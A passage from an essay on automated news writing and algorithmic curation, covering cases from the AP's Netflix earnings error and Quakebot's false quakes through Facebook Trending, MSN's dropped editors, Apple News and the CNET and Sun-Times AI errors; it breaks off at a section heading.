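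On the same day, the AP published a story by one of its reporters, Associated Press' *Netflix delivers strong 2Q with 3.3 million more customers* (2015), which correctly put the profit two cents a share above forecasts. The agency had sent out two opposite accounts of the same results, and evidently nobody compared them in time. The reporter's story gave the wrong date for the split, and Liedtke, in *Correction*, withdrew the statement that it had happened the week before. The automated story, by contrast, had reported good results as bad.

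Zacks Investment Research, which supplied the AP's data, had sent figures that were not adjusted for the split. Patterson thought it wrong to blame automation, saying "If the data's bad you get a bad story." But Wordsmith had no rule to hold back a story containing an unusual number, and a reporter who got the same figures could have asked about them. Netflix had been the best-performing share in the S&P 500 that year, so anyone who followed the company would have known a 71 per cent fall could not be right. The AP corrected the story, but the *Los Angeles Times* and the broadcaster CNBC had already carried it, and uncorrected copies stayed online elsewhere.

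A programmer could have written a rule to hold any story in which a share price had moved by more than half. The rule would also hold stories about real collapses, but those deserve a reporter anyway. Klackspark, a Swedish site launched in 2016 to cover every local football match in one province, had a somewhat similar system. Its software automatically published short match reports and alerted the site's 14 reporters to anything unusual. When a girl scored ten goals in one game, a reporter phoned her, and his article was among the site's most read that week.

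### An earthquake from 1925

The *Los Angeles Times* had been using a program called Quakebot since 2011 to write short reports of earthquakes. It received emails about earthquakes from the US Geological Survey and compared each magnitude with a threshold for the location. Ken Schwencke, the journalist and programmer who built it, set the thresholds at 2.5 in Los Angeles County, 3.0 in the rest of California, 4.5 in the rest of the United States and 6.0 elsewhere. If an earthquake was big enough, the program could fill in a template and leave a draft for an editor to publish. Schwencke used drafts partly because large earthquakes far away could cause false readings of smaller ones nearby.

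In May 2015, waves from an earthquake off Alaska and another off Japan led the USGS's automatic system to falsely report three earthquakes in northern California, with magnitudes of about 5. Quakebot wrote a story about each, and editors published all three. Seismologists had deleted the first report within 15 minutes, but a software fault kept the deletion messages from reaching people who got the alerts by email, according to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*. An editor could have checked another USGS service, which counted tweets containing the word "earthquake". It showed 56 a minute when the agency reported the real earthquake off Japan, and none for the false ones.

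At 4.49 p.m. on 21 June 2017, the USGS sent a mistaken alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The record was of the earthquake that wrecked the city on 29 June 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been updating its location in the agency's database, and the notification software misread the year as 2025 and emailed the record as a new earthquake. The *Times* published a Quakebot story and a tweet. The paper's first update, at 4.55, acknowledged that the report was wrong, so the false version stood for six minutes at most.

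The newspaper told iMediaEthics (*No LA Earthquake*, 2017) that an editor reviewed every Quakebot post before publication, but it had called the deleted tweet "automated". The tweet may have skipped the review, or an editor may have approved it without noticing the date. The alert emails carried a warning that no seismologist had reviewed the information, CBS News reported. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, few other news organisations ran the story, because the alert gave a date eight years in the future.

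As in the United Airlines case, the software accepted a date that a computer had supplied. This error would have been easier to catch than the Netflix one, since a single line of code can reject an earthquake dated in the future. People in Los Angeles could also have recognized the error because, as the *Times* later explained, they would have felt a real earthquake of that size before the email arrived.

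The USGS accepts some false alarms because stricter checks had kept genuine reports from going out. After the 1925 error it changed its software, and the agency's Bob DeGroot told iMediaEthics that a person would now have to confirm such alerts. The USGS, which supplied the newspaper's data, therefore took on part of the checking that had failed at the newspaper.

### Decisions made in advance

Mr. Gates decided on each story as it reached him, but Patterson and her colleagues had to decide before the data existed which comparisons mattered, what counted as a large difference from a forecast, and when a miss belonged in the headline. "Even then you might not think of every variable," she said. A wire editor's lapse affected one night's paper, but a mistake in a template recurs in every story that meets the same conditions until someone changes the code. A correction to the template also lasts,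 whereas a tired reporter told to be careful may make the same mistake again.

Much of the news written from data was careful journalism. In 2013 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used a template to write profiles of more than 52,000 schools, comparing each with another school. Its editors limited the comparisons to schools in the same district or state, because schools in California and Chicago could have similar figures for quite different reasons. Most of the first drafts had errors, usually numbers in the wrong place, and the editors marked up drafts until the developers had fixed the rules.

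Journalists thus built their choices about selection and wording into the software, while the data suppliers did most of the checking. At Zacks, analysts read company filings and press releases and typed in the numbers. The AP's stories named Zacks as the source of the analysts' forecasts, and a note at the end credited it with the data. The suppliers were often good at their work, but nobody had hired them to check whether a finished news story made sense. That check was dropped for most companies, and its absence went unnoticed until a story about a company as well known as Netflix revealed it.

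### Carlson's objection and the companies nobody covered

In *Automating Authority?*, the communication scholar Matt Carlson (2016) started from a computer science paper about choosing front-page news. That paper opened by arguing that editors may select worthless stories by accident or because of their own views, so someone needed to develop algorithms to do the job. Carlson thought this assumed too much. Journalists, unlike doctors, have no body of specialist knowledge that outsiders cannot follow, so their authority rests on the claim that they can judge what matters. But journalists also value objectivity, which makes it awkward for them to defend their own judgment. An algorithm looks more objective than a human editor, and journalists have trouble explaining what journalism would lose by using one.

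*Automating judgment?* (Carlson, 2018) argued that algorithmic judgment differs from a journalist's and gains ground through two beliefs: that human subjectivity is suspect and that algorithms are objective. The AP's template supports Carlson on the second. Its headline was about whether a company had met analysts' forecasts, which matters most to people who own shares. Gibbs said that the AP wrote for people who were likelier to have shopped at Walmart than to own its stock, and a reader in Battle Creek might have cared more about jobs. The template led with the investor's question for thousands of companies. Financial reporters had long written headlines the same way, though, so the program mostly copied an existing habit.

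The best reply to Carlson is that automation did not replace editors' judgment about most of these companies, because journalists were not writing about their earnings. Between 2012 and 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* covered fewer than 1 per cent of American listed companies' earnings announcements, and even Dow Jones's specialist newswire wrote articles about fewer than 18 per cent. The *Los Angeles Times*'s Homicide Report is a stronger example. Before 2007 the printed paper covered about a tenth of the county's nearly 1,000 killings a year, usually the most sensational. Reporters tried to list every killing on a blog but gave up in November 2008, partly for lack of staff. In 2010 the paper began generating the entries from coroner's records and could include every victim. Reporters used the entries as leads for fuller stories.

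This answers the complaint about selection better than the one about verification. A short story about a neglected company is probably better than none if its figures are right. But if the figures are wrong, a small company is less likely than Netflix to have readers who notice, or a reporter writing about it the same day.

### Earnings news in 2026

Financial agencies went further than the AP because their customers pay for speed. "You can't compete if you don't automate," Reginald Chua, an executive editor at Thomson Reuters, told Columbia Journalism Review. By mid-2017, 11 of 14 news agencies in a survey that Diakopoulos cites were using or developing automated writing, mostly for finance and sport.

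Reuters has since increased its earnings coverage by 400 per cent and publishes in six to eight seconds, according to Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Accuracy*. The study used public documents and industry reports, so the figures may be biased in the company's favour. At that speed an editor could read perhaps thirty words before publication, about a quarter of a typical AP earnings story. Checks for odd numbers must therefore be built into the data or the rules beforehand, or errors must be corrected after publication. A wrong figure in a template story can usually be traced to a particular row or rule, which is an advantage over text written by language models.

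## News feeds and home pages that lost their editors, 2014–2023

The AP sent every customer the same automated earnings story. Facebook, which had more than a billion users by 2014, used software to order the day's posts differently for each user. Some home pages that editors had run by hand later adopted the same method, most notably MSN, Microsoft's news site, in 2020.

### Ranking by predicted response

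Facebook launched News Feed in 2006. In *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016), the company explained that it ranks posts because people share far more than anyone could read, and that users leave dissatisfied when the ranking is wrong. It therefore had both a practical and a commercial reason to care about the order.

A feed of this kind begins by collecting the posts a person could see, such as those from friends and from pages he follows. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely he is to like, comment on, share or hide each one. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

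score = Σ *w*(action) × *P*(action)

In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben live in a town with contaminated water. A local paper has posted a report about it, and someone they both know has posted a wedding photograph. A like counts as 1 point, a comment as 4, a share as 6 and a hide as −20.

| Reader and post | Like | Comment | Share | Hide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, water report | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
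| Ann, wedding photograph | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Ben, water report | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Ben, wedding photograph | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.08 |

Ben sees the water report first, and Ann sees the photograph. If she closes the app then, she may drink the water. The formula has no term for whether a report is true or whether its readers need it, so a false report that people were more eager to share would score higher than the water report. A wire editor would have shown both of them the water report and left out the photograph, though Ann may well have preferred it.

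Choosing the weights is an editorial decision, even if nobody at the company calls it one. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argued that no feed is neutral, because its training already treats something, such as a large number of views, as good. Changing what counts as good can reduce visits. In November 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and had tried ranking those posts lower. People then opened Facebook less often, and the company settled on a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

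Personal ranking also makes complaints harder. Anyone could see that the *New York Times* had put its 1976 story about Black Americans and the bicentennial on page 62. Ann cannot see Ben's feed, so she cannot tell that Facebook ranked the water report low for her in particular.

Facebook kept the formula secret and changed it constantly. DeVito (2017), in *From Editors to Algorithms*, got round this by analysing what the company had written in its patents, press releases and filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The analysis produced nine values that drove the choice of stories:

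- the user's relationships with friends
- interests the user had stated
- earlier engagement by users
- preferences the software inferred
- the age of the post
- Facebook's own priorities
- the user's relationships with pages
- dislikes the user had expressed
- the quality of the content

Friendship influenced all the other values on DeVito's list. In June 2016 Facebook announced that it would give even more room to posts from friends and family. Most of the values on the list describe the reader, while most of the factors that Galtung and Ruge proposed in 1965 describe the event. Post age overlaps with an editor's sense of timing, and content quality might have covered some of an editor's other judgments, but nothing on the list amounts to checking a report. DeVito's method could show only what Facebook had put in writing, not how much each value counted on a given day.

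Facebook denied that it was making editorial judgments, saying it was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about", as The Daily Signal's *Facebook Says Its Integrity Depends on Being 'a Platform for All Ideas'* reported. In 2015 it told users that they controlled the feed by showing what interested them. Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, accepted on his blog PressThink that the feed's designers were not choosing the day's most important stories as a front-page editor would. But he objected to the idea that users had taken over the job, and asked where his controls were if he was the editor of his News Feed.

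### The curators of Facebook Trending

Facebook used people to make news judgments for Trending, a list of popular topics in a small box at the edge of the page. Trending opened in January 2014, and that July Facebook contracted Accenture, a consulting firm, to hire a team to review and describe the topics, according to Facebook's (2016) letter to Senator John Thune. Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook's trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* cited a *Guardian* report that Facebook had moved away from a purely automatic list after critics complained that it showed too little of the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. This criticism can explain only part of the decision, because the police shooting that started the unrest took place in August, a month after the contract.

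Ferguson exposed a weakness in the software, which looked for unusual increases in the number of posts about a subject. When that number stayed high for days, the subject dropped off the list because posts were no longer increasing. Facebook acknowledged to Thune that its reviewers had added "Ferguson" by hand to correct this error.

The curators worked from written guidelines that covered several of the editorial functions. For selection, a topic had to be tied to a real event. The software detected "#lunch" because people write it every day around noon, but it didn't qualify as news. *Information About Trending Topics*, by Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice-president of global operations, put the share of topics that reviewers rejected at about 40 per cent, while the letter to Thune put it at up to half.

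Reviewers rejected events more than two days old unless something significant had happened since. If a topic had too few sources, they could set a timer and check it again later, much as Mr. Gates waited for a fuller story. Curators could state something as fact only if at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand had reported it. Otherwise they had to attribute it. They also wrote the short descriptions that users saw, which more experienced colleagues copy-edited.

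Facebook's curators judged the scale of a story from the front pages of ten news organisations, including the BBC, Fox News and the *New York Times*, as wire editors had judged it from the AP's budget. A topic that led the coverage on five of the sites received a "national" boost, and one that led on all ten received a "major" boost. Both made the topic somewhat more likely to appear in a user's personal list. The leaked guidelines that Quartz described had a further level, "Nuclear", for stories that came along one to three times a year. Facebook told Thune that it had used the highest level, in its current form, only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels.

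### The accusation of political bias

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by unnamed former curators that their team had routinely kept conservative topics off Facebook's Trending list even when they were popular, and that managers had told them to add some stories by hand. Facebook denied inserting stories artificially. Three days later the *Guardian* published the curators' 21 pages of guidelines, which had sections on "injecting" and "blacklisting" topics. Facebook responded that it used injection to replace a poor label with a better one, such as "Kentucky Derby" for "Thoroughbred Horse Racing", and that a blacklisted topic could return within a day. It then renamed the two procedures "topic correction" and "revisit".

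Senator Thune, who chaired the committee that oversees communications, asked Facebook for an explanation. Facebook interviewed the reviewers and checked more than 600 decisions about people and subjects named in the press. It found that curators had accepted Senator Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Senator Rand Paul 50 times. It also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days, classing topics as liberal or conservative by the declared politics of the people who posted about them. Curators had approved and boosted liberal and conservative topics at almost identical rates, and topics popular with both sides at higher rates.

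Facebook's investigation is decent evidence about the spring of 2016 but weaker evidence about the period the former curators described. Facebook was investigating itself, and it had no reliable logs from before December 2014. It also found a rule that could have produced the pattern the curators complained of. Until July 2015 a curator could not accept a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. A story that only small conservative sites were covering would often have failed this test, whatever the curator thought of it. Rosen made a similar point in The Baron's *Newsfeed saga unmasks the human face of Facebook*. He suggested that curators with no authority in the company wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes, and that the easiest way was to take only what major outlets had published. Conservative stories might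 then go missing "for reasons of bureaucracy more than bias".

Facebook found no systematic bias but still promised to reduce the curators' discretion. It stopped using the ten outlets, the list of a thousand and the feed of headlines from news sites. It also withdrew a rule that let reviewers set aside topics from unreliable sources. Facebook told Senator Thune in writing that reviewers had seldom used the rule, but that deciding which sources were unreliable gave them more discretion than the company had intended.

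### The Megyn Kelly story

On Friday 26 August 2016 Facebook announced in its *Search FYI* that people would no longer write descriptions of Trending topics. Users would instead see the topic's name, such as "NASA", the number of people discussing it, and an excerpt that software had taken from an article. The company wanted to offer Trending in more countries, which it thought would be hard if people had to summarise every topic, and it wanted its staff to make fewer individual decisions. The Trending contractors learned at four that afternoon that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by five, according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. Quartz counted 15 to 18 of them, while Lichterman (2016) gave 26. Engineers took over the review.

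By Sunday, Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly was among the top topics. The attached story falsely claimed that Fox had dismissed her for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Made This Sketchy Website's Fake Story A Top Trending Topic* found that it came from Ending the Fed, a site that often republished false stories. The Washington Times (2016) pointed out that the article misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence. The story stayed on the list for much of Sunday and into Monday.

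Scripps News followed the links and found that Ending the Fed cited a site called National Insider Politics, which cited another site, Conservative 101, which cited a *Vanity Fair* article about a feud between Kelly and her colleague Bill O'Reilly. The *Vanity Fair* article did not call Kelly a secret liberal. Anyone who had clicked through would have discovered this in a few minutes.

Osofsky's apology said that the topic had enough articles and posts to qualify and that the review team "accepted it thinking it was a real-world topic", though many reports blamed an algorithm for the mistake. People were still checking the list, but under different rules. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* compared the instructions for the curators with those for the engineers. Facebook had told the curators to verify topics independently, for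 example by looking at Google News, and they could reject an article as biased or as clickbait. It told the engineers to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or one recent article with five related posts. A topic reported only by three sites that copy one another would pass that test. Under the guidelines in force that spring, a curator who accepted the topic would still have had to attribute the claim to its source, unless at least three outlets on Facebook's list had reported it.

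Verification had weakened considerably, but Facebook changed the staff and the rules together, so it is unclear from this case how much the change of staff contributed. Engineers might have stopped the story if they had applied the old rules, and even curators would have had little ground for refusing it under the new ones.

Trending also lacked editorial restraint. In the same few days it showed users the topic "#McChicken", which led to stories about a video of a man using a sandwich in a sex act. Facebook told reporters that the topic did not break its content policy and that any topic reflecting a real event could appear, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016).

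The *Washington Post* logged the topics that appeared on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five stories that were plainly fake and three that were badly wrong, roughly one every two working days. The eight included a tabloid's claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition, a joke about magical features in the new iPhone and an item from a satirical sports site. The newspaper warned that it had probably missed others, since each user saw a personal list. It had kept no such log while the curators were at work, so it could not compare the two periods directly.

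Removing a false story from Trending did not remove it from Facebook. Poynter (2016) found that Conservative 101's page posted the Kelly story again on 10 September under nearly the same headline, and that the post drew 13,000 reactions. Facebook relied mainly on users to flag such posts. On the day of the Kelly apology, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told a student in Italy that Facebook was "a tech company, not a media company", BuzzFeed News reported in *How Facebook fell into a fake news trap of its own making*.

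In January 2017, Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) announced that Trending would show a publisher's headline under each topic and give everyone in a region the same list. Facebook also began to consider how many publishers were covering a subject, as Google News had done since 2002. Trending was becoming a shared page again, with an order that depended on editors elsewhere. It closed in June 2018. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) explained that it had reached only five countries, had supplied under 1.5 per cent of publishers' clicks from Facebook and seemed less and less useful to the people who saw it. News Feed, which had never had curators, supplied far more clicks. Facebook later returned to editors for a separate section, Facebook News, which was curated mainly by people when it opened in Britain in 2021, according to MediaCat's *Interview with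 the Editor*.

### MSN before and after 2020

MSN was a much larger operation than Trending. It republished articles from partners such as the *Guardian* and CNN and shared the advertising revenue with them, and it was the first page many people saw when they opened a browser on a Windows computer. In 2018 it employed more than 800 editors around the world to choose and arrange the stories, according to O'Sullivan and Gordon's November 2023 CNN report, *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*.

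These editors made many of the judgments that a wire desk used to make, though they did not report the news. They chose the stories, headlines and pictures, according to RNZ's *MSN replacing some journalists with robots* (2020). They also kept violent and unsuitable material off the front page under guidelines that one of them called very strict, according to Gizmodo Australia. Ryn Pfeuffer, an MSN contractor on and off for eight years, told CNN that she had chosen lifestyle stories alongside veteran journalists. The team tried to cover subjects fairly from all sides. She said they were careful because their choices could influence what a great many readers thought.

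In May 2020 Pfeuffer learned by phone that Microsoft was laying off her whole team. Press Gazette's *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract* reported that dozens of other contractors in the United States lost their jobs at about the same time, as did 27 people in Britain whom the news agency PA Media employed to run the MSN site. Microsoft told CNN that it began moving to a personalised feed in 2020. It cut more jobs that July. A former employee said that the people who remained were there mainly to prevent further gaffes, according to IOL's *Microsoft jettisons MSN jobs moving further away from human editors*.

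The first well-known mistake came about a week after the May layoffs. MSN republished an article in which the singer Jade Thirlwall, of the British group Little Mix, described the racism she had met at school, and the software illustrated it with a photograph of her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock. Both women are of mixed race, and Thirlwall complained publicly that the site had confused them. Microsoft blamed a feature it was testing, which replaced the article's first picture with another from the same article, so that the headline looked like a caption. If so, the software did not mistake one woman for the other, because it never checked who was in the photograph. On a picture desk, that check is part of verification. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI editor uses photo of wrong mixed race popstar* (2020) noted that the remaining staff were then warned that the software might publish the *Guardian*'s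 report of the mistake, and were told to remove it.

In September 2023 MSN carried an article about the death of Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player, under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Most likely, a program had rewritten someone else's obituary by swapping words for rough synonyms, and had turned "dead" into "useless". The article came from an outside site, so Microsoft's software may not have written any of it, but MSN no longer had anyone read the headline. Its software also did not compare the article with the many sound reports of Hunter's death that it could have used instead.

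The following month MSN republished a false story that Dean Preston, a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors, had resigned after criticism from Elon Musk. MSN did not verify the story, though one call to Preston's office would have settled the matter, as a call to United Airlines would have in 2008. In August the site had carried a false claim that President Biden fell asleep during a moment of silence for victims of the Maui wildfire.

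At the end of October MSN republished the *Guardian*'s report on Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead with head injuries at a school in Sydney. Beside it, the software put a poll asking readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. The system lacked an editor's restraint, and an accuracy check would not have stopped the poll because nothing in it was untrue. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president that the poll could distress the family and had damaged the reputation of the journalists who wrote the article, and that the *Guardian* had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its work. The publisher was thus blamed for words it had not written, a complaint that became common once phones began to summarise the news. Microsoft switched off all polls on news articles and promised to investigate.

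Pfeuffer told CNN that her team would never have prominently featured the sites behind some of these stories. She was not a neutral witness, since she had lost her job to the new system, but others who had worked there agreed. Their account is more persuasive on the Preston story, which came from an obscure source, than on the photograph, because newspapers with full picture desks have made similar mistakes. Nobody seems to have counted MSN's errors before 2020, when an editor's mistake would have attracted less attention than one by a "robot". Microsoft declined to tell CNN how many editors it still had.

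Microsoft made two separate changes that may explain the decline. It let software rank the stories, and at some point it also let in publishers that its editors would have turned away. It acknowledged a problem with "low quality articles" and said it was working with its partners to make sure they met its standards. A strict list of sources would have kept out the Preston story even with nobody reading the page, but it would not have prevented the poll, because the *Guardian* would have been on the list.

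### An edited section beside an automatic one

Apple News offered a better comparison than MSN because it showed the same readers an edited section and an automated one at the same time. Apple's editors chose five Top Stories from the 100 to 200 that publishers pitched to them each day. Below these, an algorithm filled Trending Stories, which had six items, or four on a small screen. The app had about 85 million monthly users.

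Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, first tested whether Apple showed users different lists of trending stories. They set one simulated iPhone's location to each of the 50 state capitals in turn and kept another at Apple's headquarters, and the two lists always matched. They then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to take screenshots on their own phones at the same moment. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 matched the researchers' list. The other nine each had one extra headline, always from the list Apple had just replaced. They concluded that Apple was not personalising the section, so they could use a single simulated phone to see what all users saw.

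They used one to collect both sections from 9 March to 9 May 2019.

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| New stories a day | 20.4 | 50.7 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common | 23.7% | 45.2% |
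| Share from the ten most common | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness of sources | 0.780 | 0.689 |

The last row is the entropy that Bloomberg's engineers used to rank groups of stories, divided by the highest value it could have with that number of sources:

evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *S*

Here *p* is each source's share of the stories and *S* is the number of sources. Evenness is 1 when every source supplies the same number of stories. Raising *S* to the power of the evenness gives the number of equally used sources that would produce the same entropy. That number is about 33 for the editors and 21 for the algorithm, although each used more than 80 sources.

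The two sections also covered different subjects. Bandy and Diakopoulos looked for phrases that were much more common in one section's headlines than in the other's. Phrases typical of Trending Stories included "Kate Middleton", "Justin Bieber", "found dead" and "Florida man". Those typical of Top Stories included "Affordable Care Act", "border wall" and "Brexit deal". Unlike the algorithm, the editors also used regional papers such as the *Miami Herald* when they suited the story.

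On these measures the editors did better at selection and proportion, at least for readers who want a wide range of sources and plenty of public affairs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, stood out in the trending headlines but never appeared in the editors' headlines. The editors may have rightly judged that the attention would pass, or they may have overlooked a politician whom readers were following closely. The audit did not test verification. It also compared only one company's editors with one company's measure of popularity, and a different algorithm, perhaps one that limited stories from any single source, could easily have narrowed the gap.

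Editors can also rely heavily on a few sources. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier study by Pete Brown, who recorded the Top Stories that Apple's editors chose in Britain. Six publishers supplied 75 per cent of the 1,031 articles he recorded, a higher concentration than the algorithm produced in the United States.

### Similar pages and willing readers

Studies of Google News found little sign of the "filter bubbles" that critics of personalised news had feared, in which people would see only what suited their existing views. According to Bandy and Diakopoulos, Mario Haim and two colleagues set up artificial users with different interests and found only minor effects on the range of news they received. Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis asked real people with different politics, living in different places, to record what Google News recommended, and the lists were very similar. The software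 had in effect produced a shared page, with five large news organisations supplying 49 per cent of the 1,653 recommended stories.

Many readers like the idea of automatic selection. Neil Thurman, Judith Moeller, Natali Helberger and Damian Trilling (2019), in *My Friends, Editors, Algorithms, and I*, analysed a survey in which 53,314 people in 26 countries said how far they agreed that various kinds of selection were a good way to get news. Overall, they rated automatic selection based on what they had read before above selection by editors and journalists. In the survey's first published results, in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* of 2016, 36 per cent favoured selection based on their own reading, 30 per cent selection by editors, and 22 per cent selection based on what their friends read. Opinions varied with age, trust in the news and worries about privacy, among other things.

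Automatic selection had a modest lead over editors, but the result makes it hard to argue that software companies imposed it on an unwilling public. The low score for friends is a little awkward for Facebook, which had built its ranking around them. The survey asked about methods in general and did not have people compare two pages. Readers can tell whether a feed suits their interests but cannot easily notice what it leaves out, so their approval is better evidence that they enjoy the feed than that it selects news well.

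Some readers objected once they saw the result. Ferris Kawar, a sustainability manager in Santa Monica, California, told CNN that a software update had changed his browser to Microsoft's and his home page to MSN. He said reading it felt like standing in line at a grocery store with the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. He went back to his old browser.

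## Language models in newsrooms and the human check, 2023–2026

The software behind Facebook's feed and MSN's home page arranged articles that people had written, and the AP's earnings program filled in phrases that its editors had approved beforehand. A language model composes its own sentences on almost any subject, so no editor can approve all its possible wording in advance, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Publishers that began using such models in late 2022 therefore usually promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person would review the text before publication. In principle, this returned verification and wording to editors, but its value in practice depended heavily on who the reviewer was and what they already knew.

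### CNET's finance explainers

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology site, began using its own program to draft short explainers on personal finance, such as how to close a bank account. According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, editors wrote an outline for each story, then expanded and edited the program's draft before publishing it. CNET ran 77 of these stories in about two months, as many as 12 in a day, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to open the author description to learn that a machine had drafted them.

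In January 2023 another technology site, Futurism, revealed the practice and then reported errors in an article on compound interest. The article had told savers that $10,000 deposited at 3 per cent a year would earn $10,300 in the first year. If *P* is the deposit, *r* the yearly rate and *n* the number of years, then

balance = *P*(1 + *r*)ⁿ

interest = *P*(1 + *r*)ⁿ − *P*

After one year the balance is $10,300 and the interest is $300, so the program had reported the balance as the interest. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* listed four more errors in the same article. The article repeated the mistake in a second example, misstated the cost of a car loan, claimed that one-year certificates of deposit compound only once a year, and confused the rate a bank quotes with the yield a saver gets after compounding.

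CNET then audited all 77 stories and corrected 41, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said only a small number needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, vague language or transposed numbers, a mistake the AP's templates had mostly eliminated. CNET also replaced phrases in one article that were "not entirely original".

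CNET had promised that its staff reviewed and fact-checked each article. Gizmodo argued that this review failed because editors normally assume a writer has tried to get things right, and read accordingly. A program makes no such effort, so an editor has to doubt every phrase, which is tiring at 12 stories a day. The audit supports this, because CNET's staff found dozens of faults in published stories once they looked for them. Nobody audited 77 explainers by CNET's human writers in the same way, so it is not clear how much worse the program was.

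### Gannett's sports reports

In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch* and other newspapers owned by Gannett, the largest American newspaper company, published dozens of automated reports on school sports. One described a game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Another, about a soccer match, opened with a programmer's placeholder where each team's mascot should have been. Readers mocked the reports online, and Gannett paused the tool in all its markets, as KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* reported.

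The tool, Lede AI, did not use a language model, though the case often appears in lists of language-model failures. Its co-founder, Jay Allred, explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that it took scores from a service where fans often report results, classed each game as a blowout, a comeback or similar, and filled in a template. It was thus a descendant of the AP's earnings program. People had written every phrase, including the one about close encounters, and other people had checked them. The placeholders came from bugs in code that Allred's small company had written in a hurry for Gannett.

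The *Dispatch*'s published principles required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether anyone had reviewed the reports before publication (*Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program*, 2023). Probably nobody had, since the placeholder was in the first sentence and an editor could have spotted it without knowing anything about soccer. A line of code that rejected any story containing double square brackets would also have caught it. Gannett had laid off 6 per cent of its news division the previous December. It had also closed a chain of suburban Columbus papers known for their local sports coverage, although some of their staff moved to the *Dispatch*.

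Allred also runs Richland Source, a local news site in Ohio that had used the software for years. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, found more than 140 articles on the site from that year with "close encounters" or a similar phrase. The site credited these reports to "Otto Newsdesk", which it labelled as an AI tool, and the editor on duty could phone coaches and add to the reports. Readers there seem to have accepted the clumsy phrases, perhaps because they knew an AI tool had written them.

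### A reading list with invented books

On 15 May 2025 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a 56-page supplement called "Heat Index", and the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed it three days later. Its summer reading list recommended 15 books. In *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, Belshaw quotes an apology in which Melissa Bell, chief executive of the company that owns the *Sun-Times*, said ten of the titles and descriptions were false. One was *Tidewater*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende, who has written no book of that name.

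Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had assembled the supplement in February with the help of AI and sold it to King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that supplies newspapers with comics, puzzles and columns. He told the *Inquirer* that he should have spent more time checking it. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but Buscaglia had not told the syndicate he used it, and evidently nobody there looked up the books. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reported that the newsroom had no part in producing or editing the section, though the paper's name was on the cover. The *Inquirer* had been buying material from King Features for more than 40 years, according to Fortune (2025).

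Nobody in Chicago read the insert either. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a vice-president of the *Sun-Times*'s owner, who said the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have edited them. Gieber's wire editors had relied on the AP in much the same way, but the AP employed editors who read the copy. Here the writer trusted the AI, the syndicate trusted the writer and the newspapers trusted the syndicate, so nobody checked the 15 titles, which one person could have looked up in a few minutes.

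The *Sun-Times* had recently cut its editorial staff by 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Bell pointed out that the paper's own staff had covered summer entertainment for years. She accepted that AI had played a part, but wrote that "people made choices to allow this to happen". The *Sun-Times* now requires licensed material to meet its editorial standards and carry a label showing where it came from.

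### McClatchy's second versions

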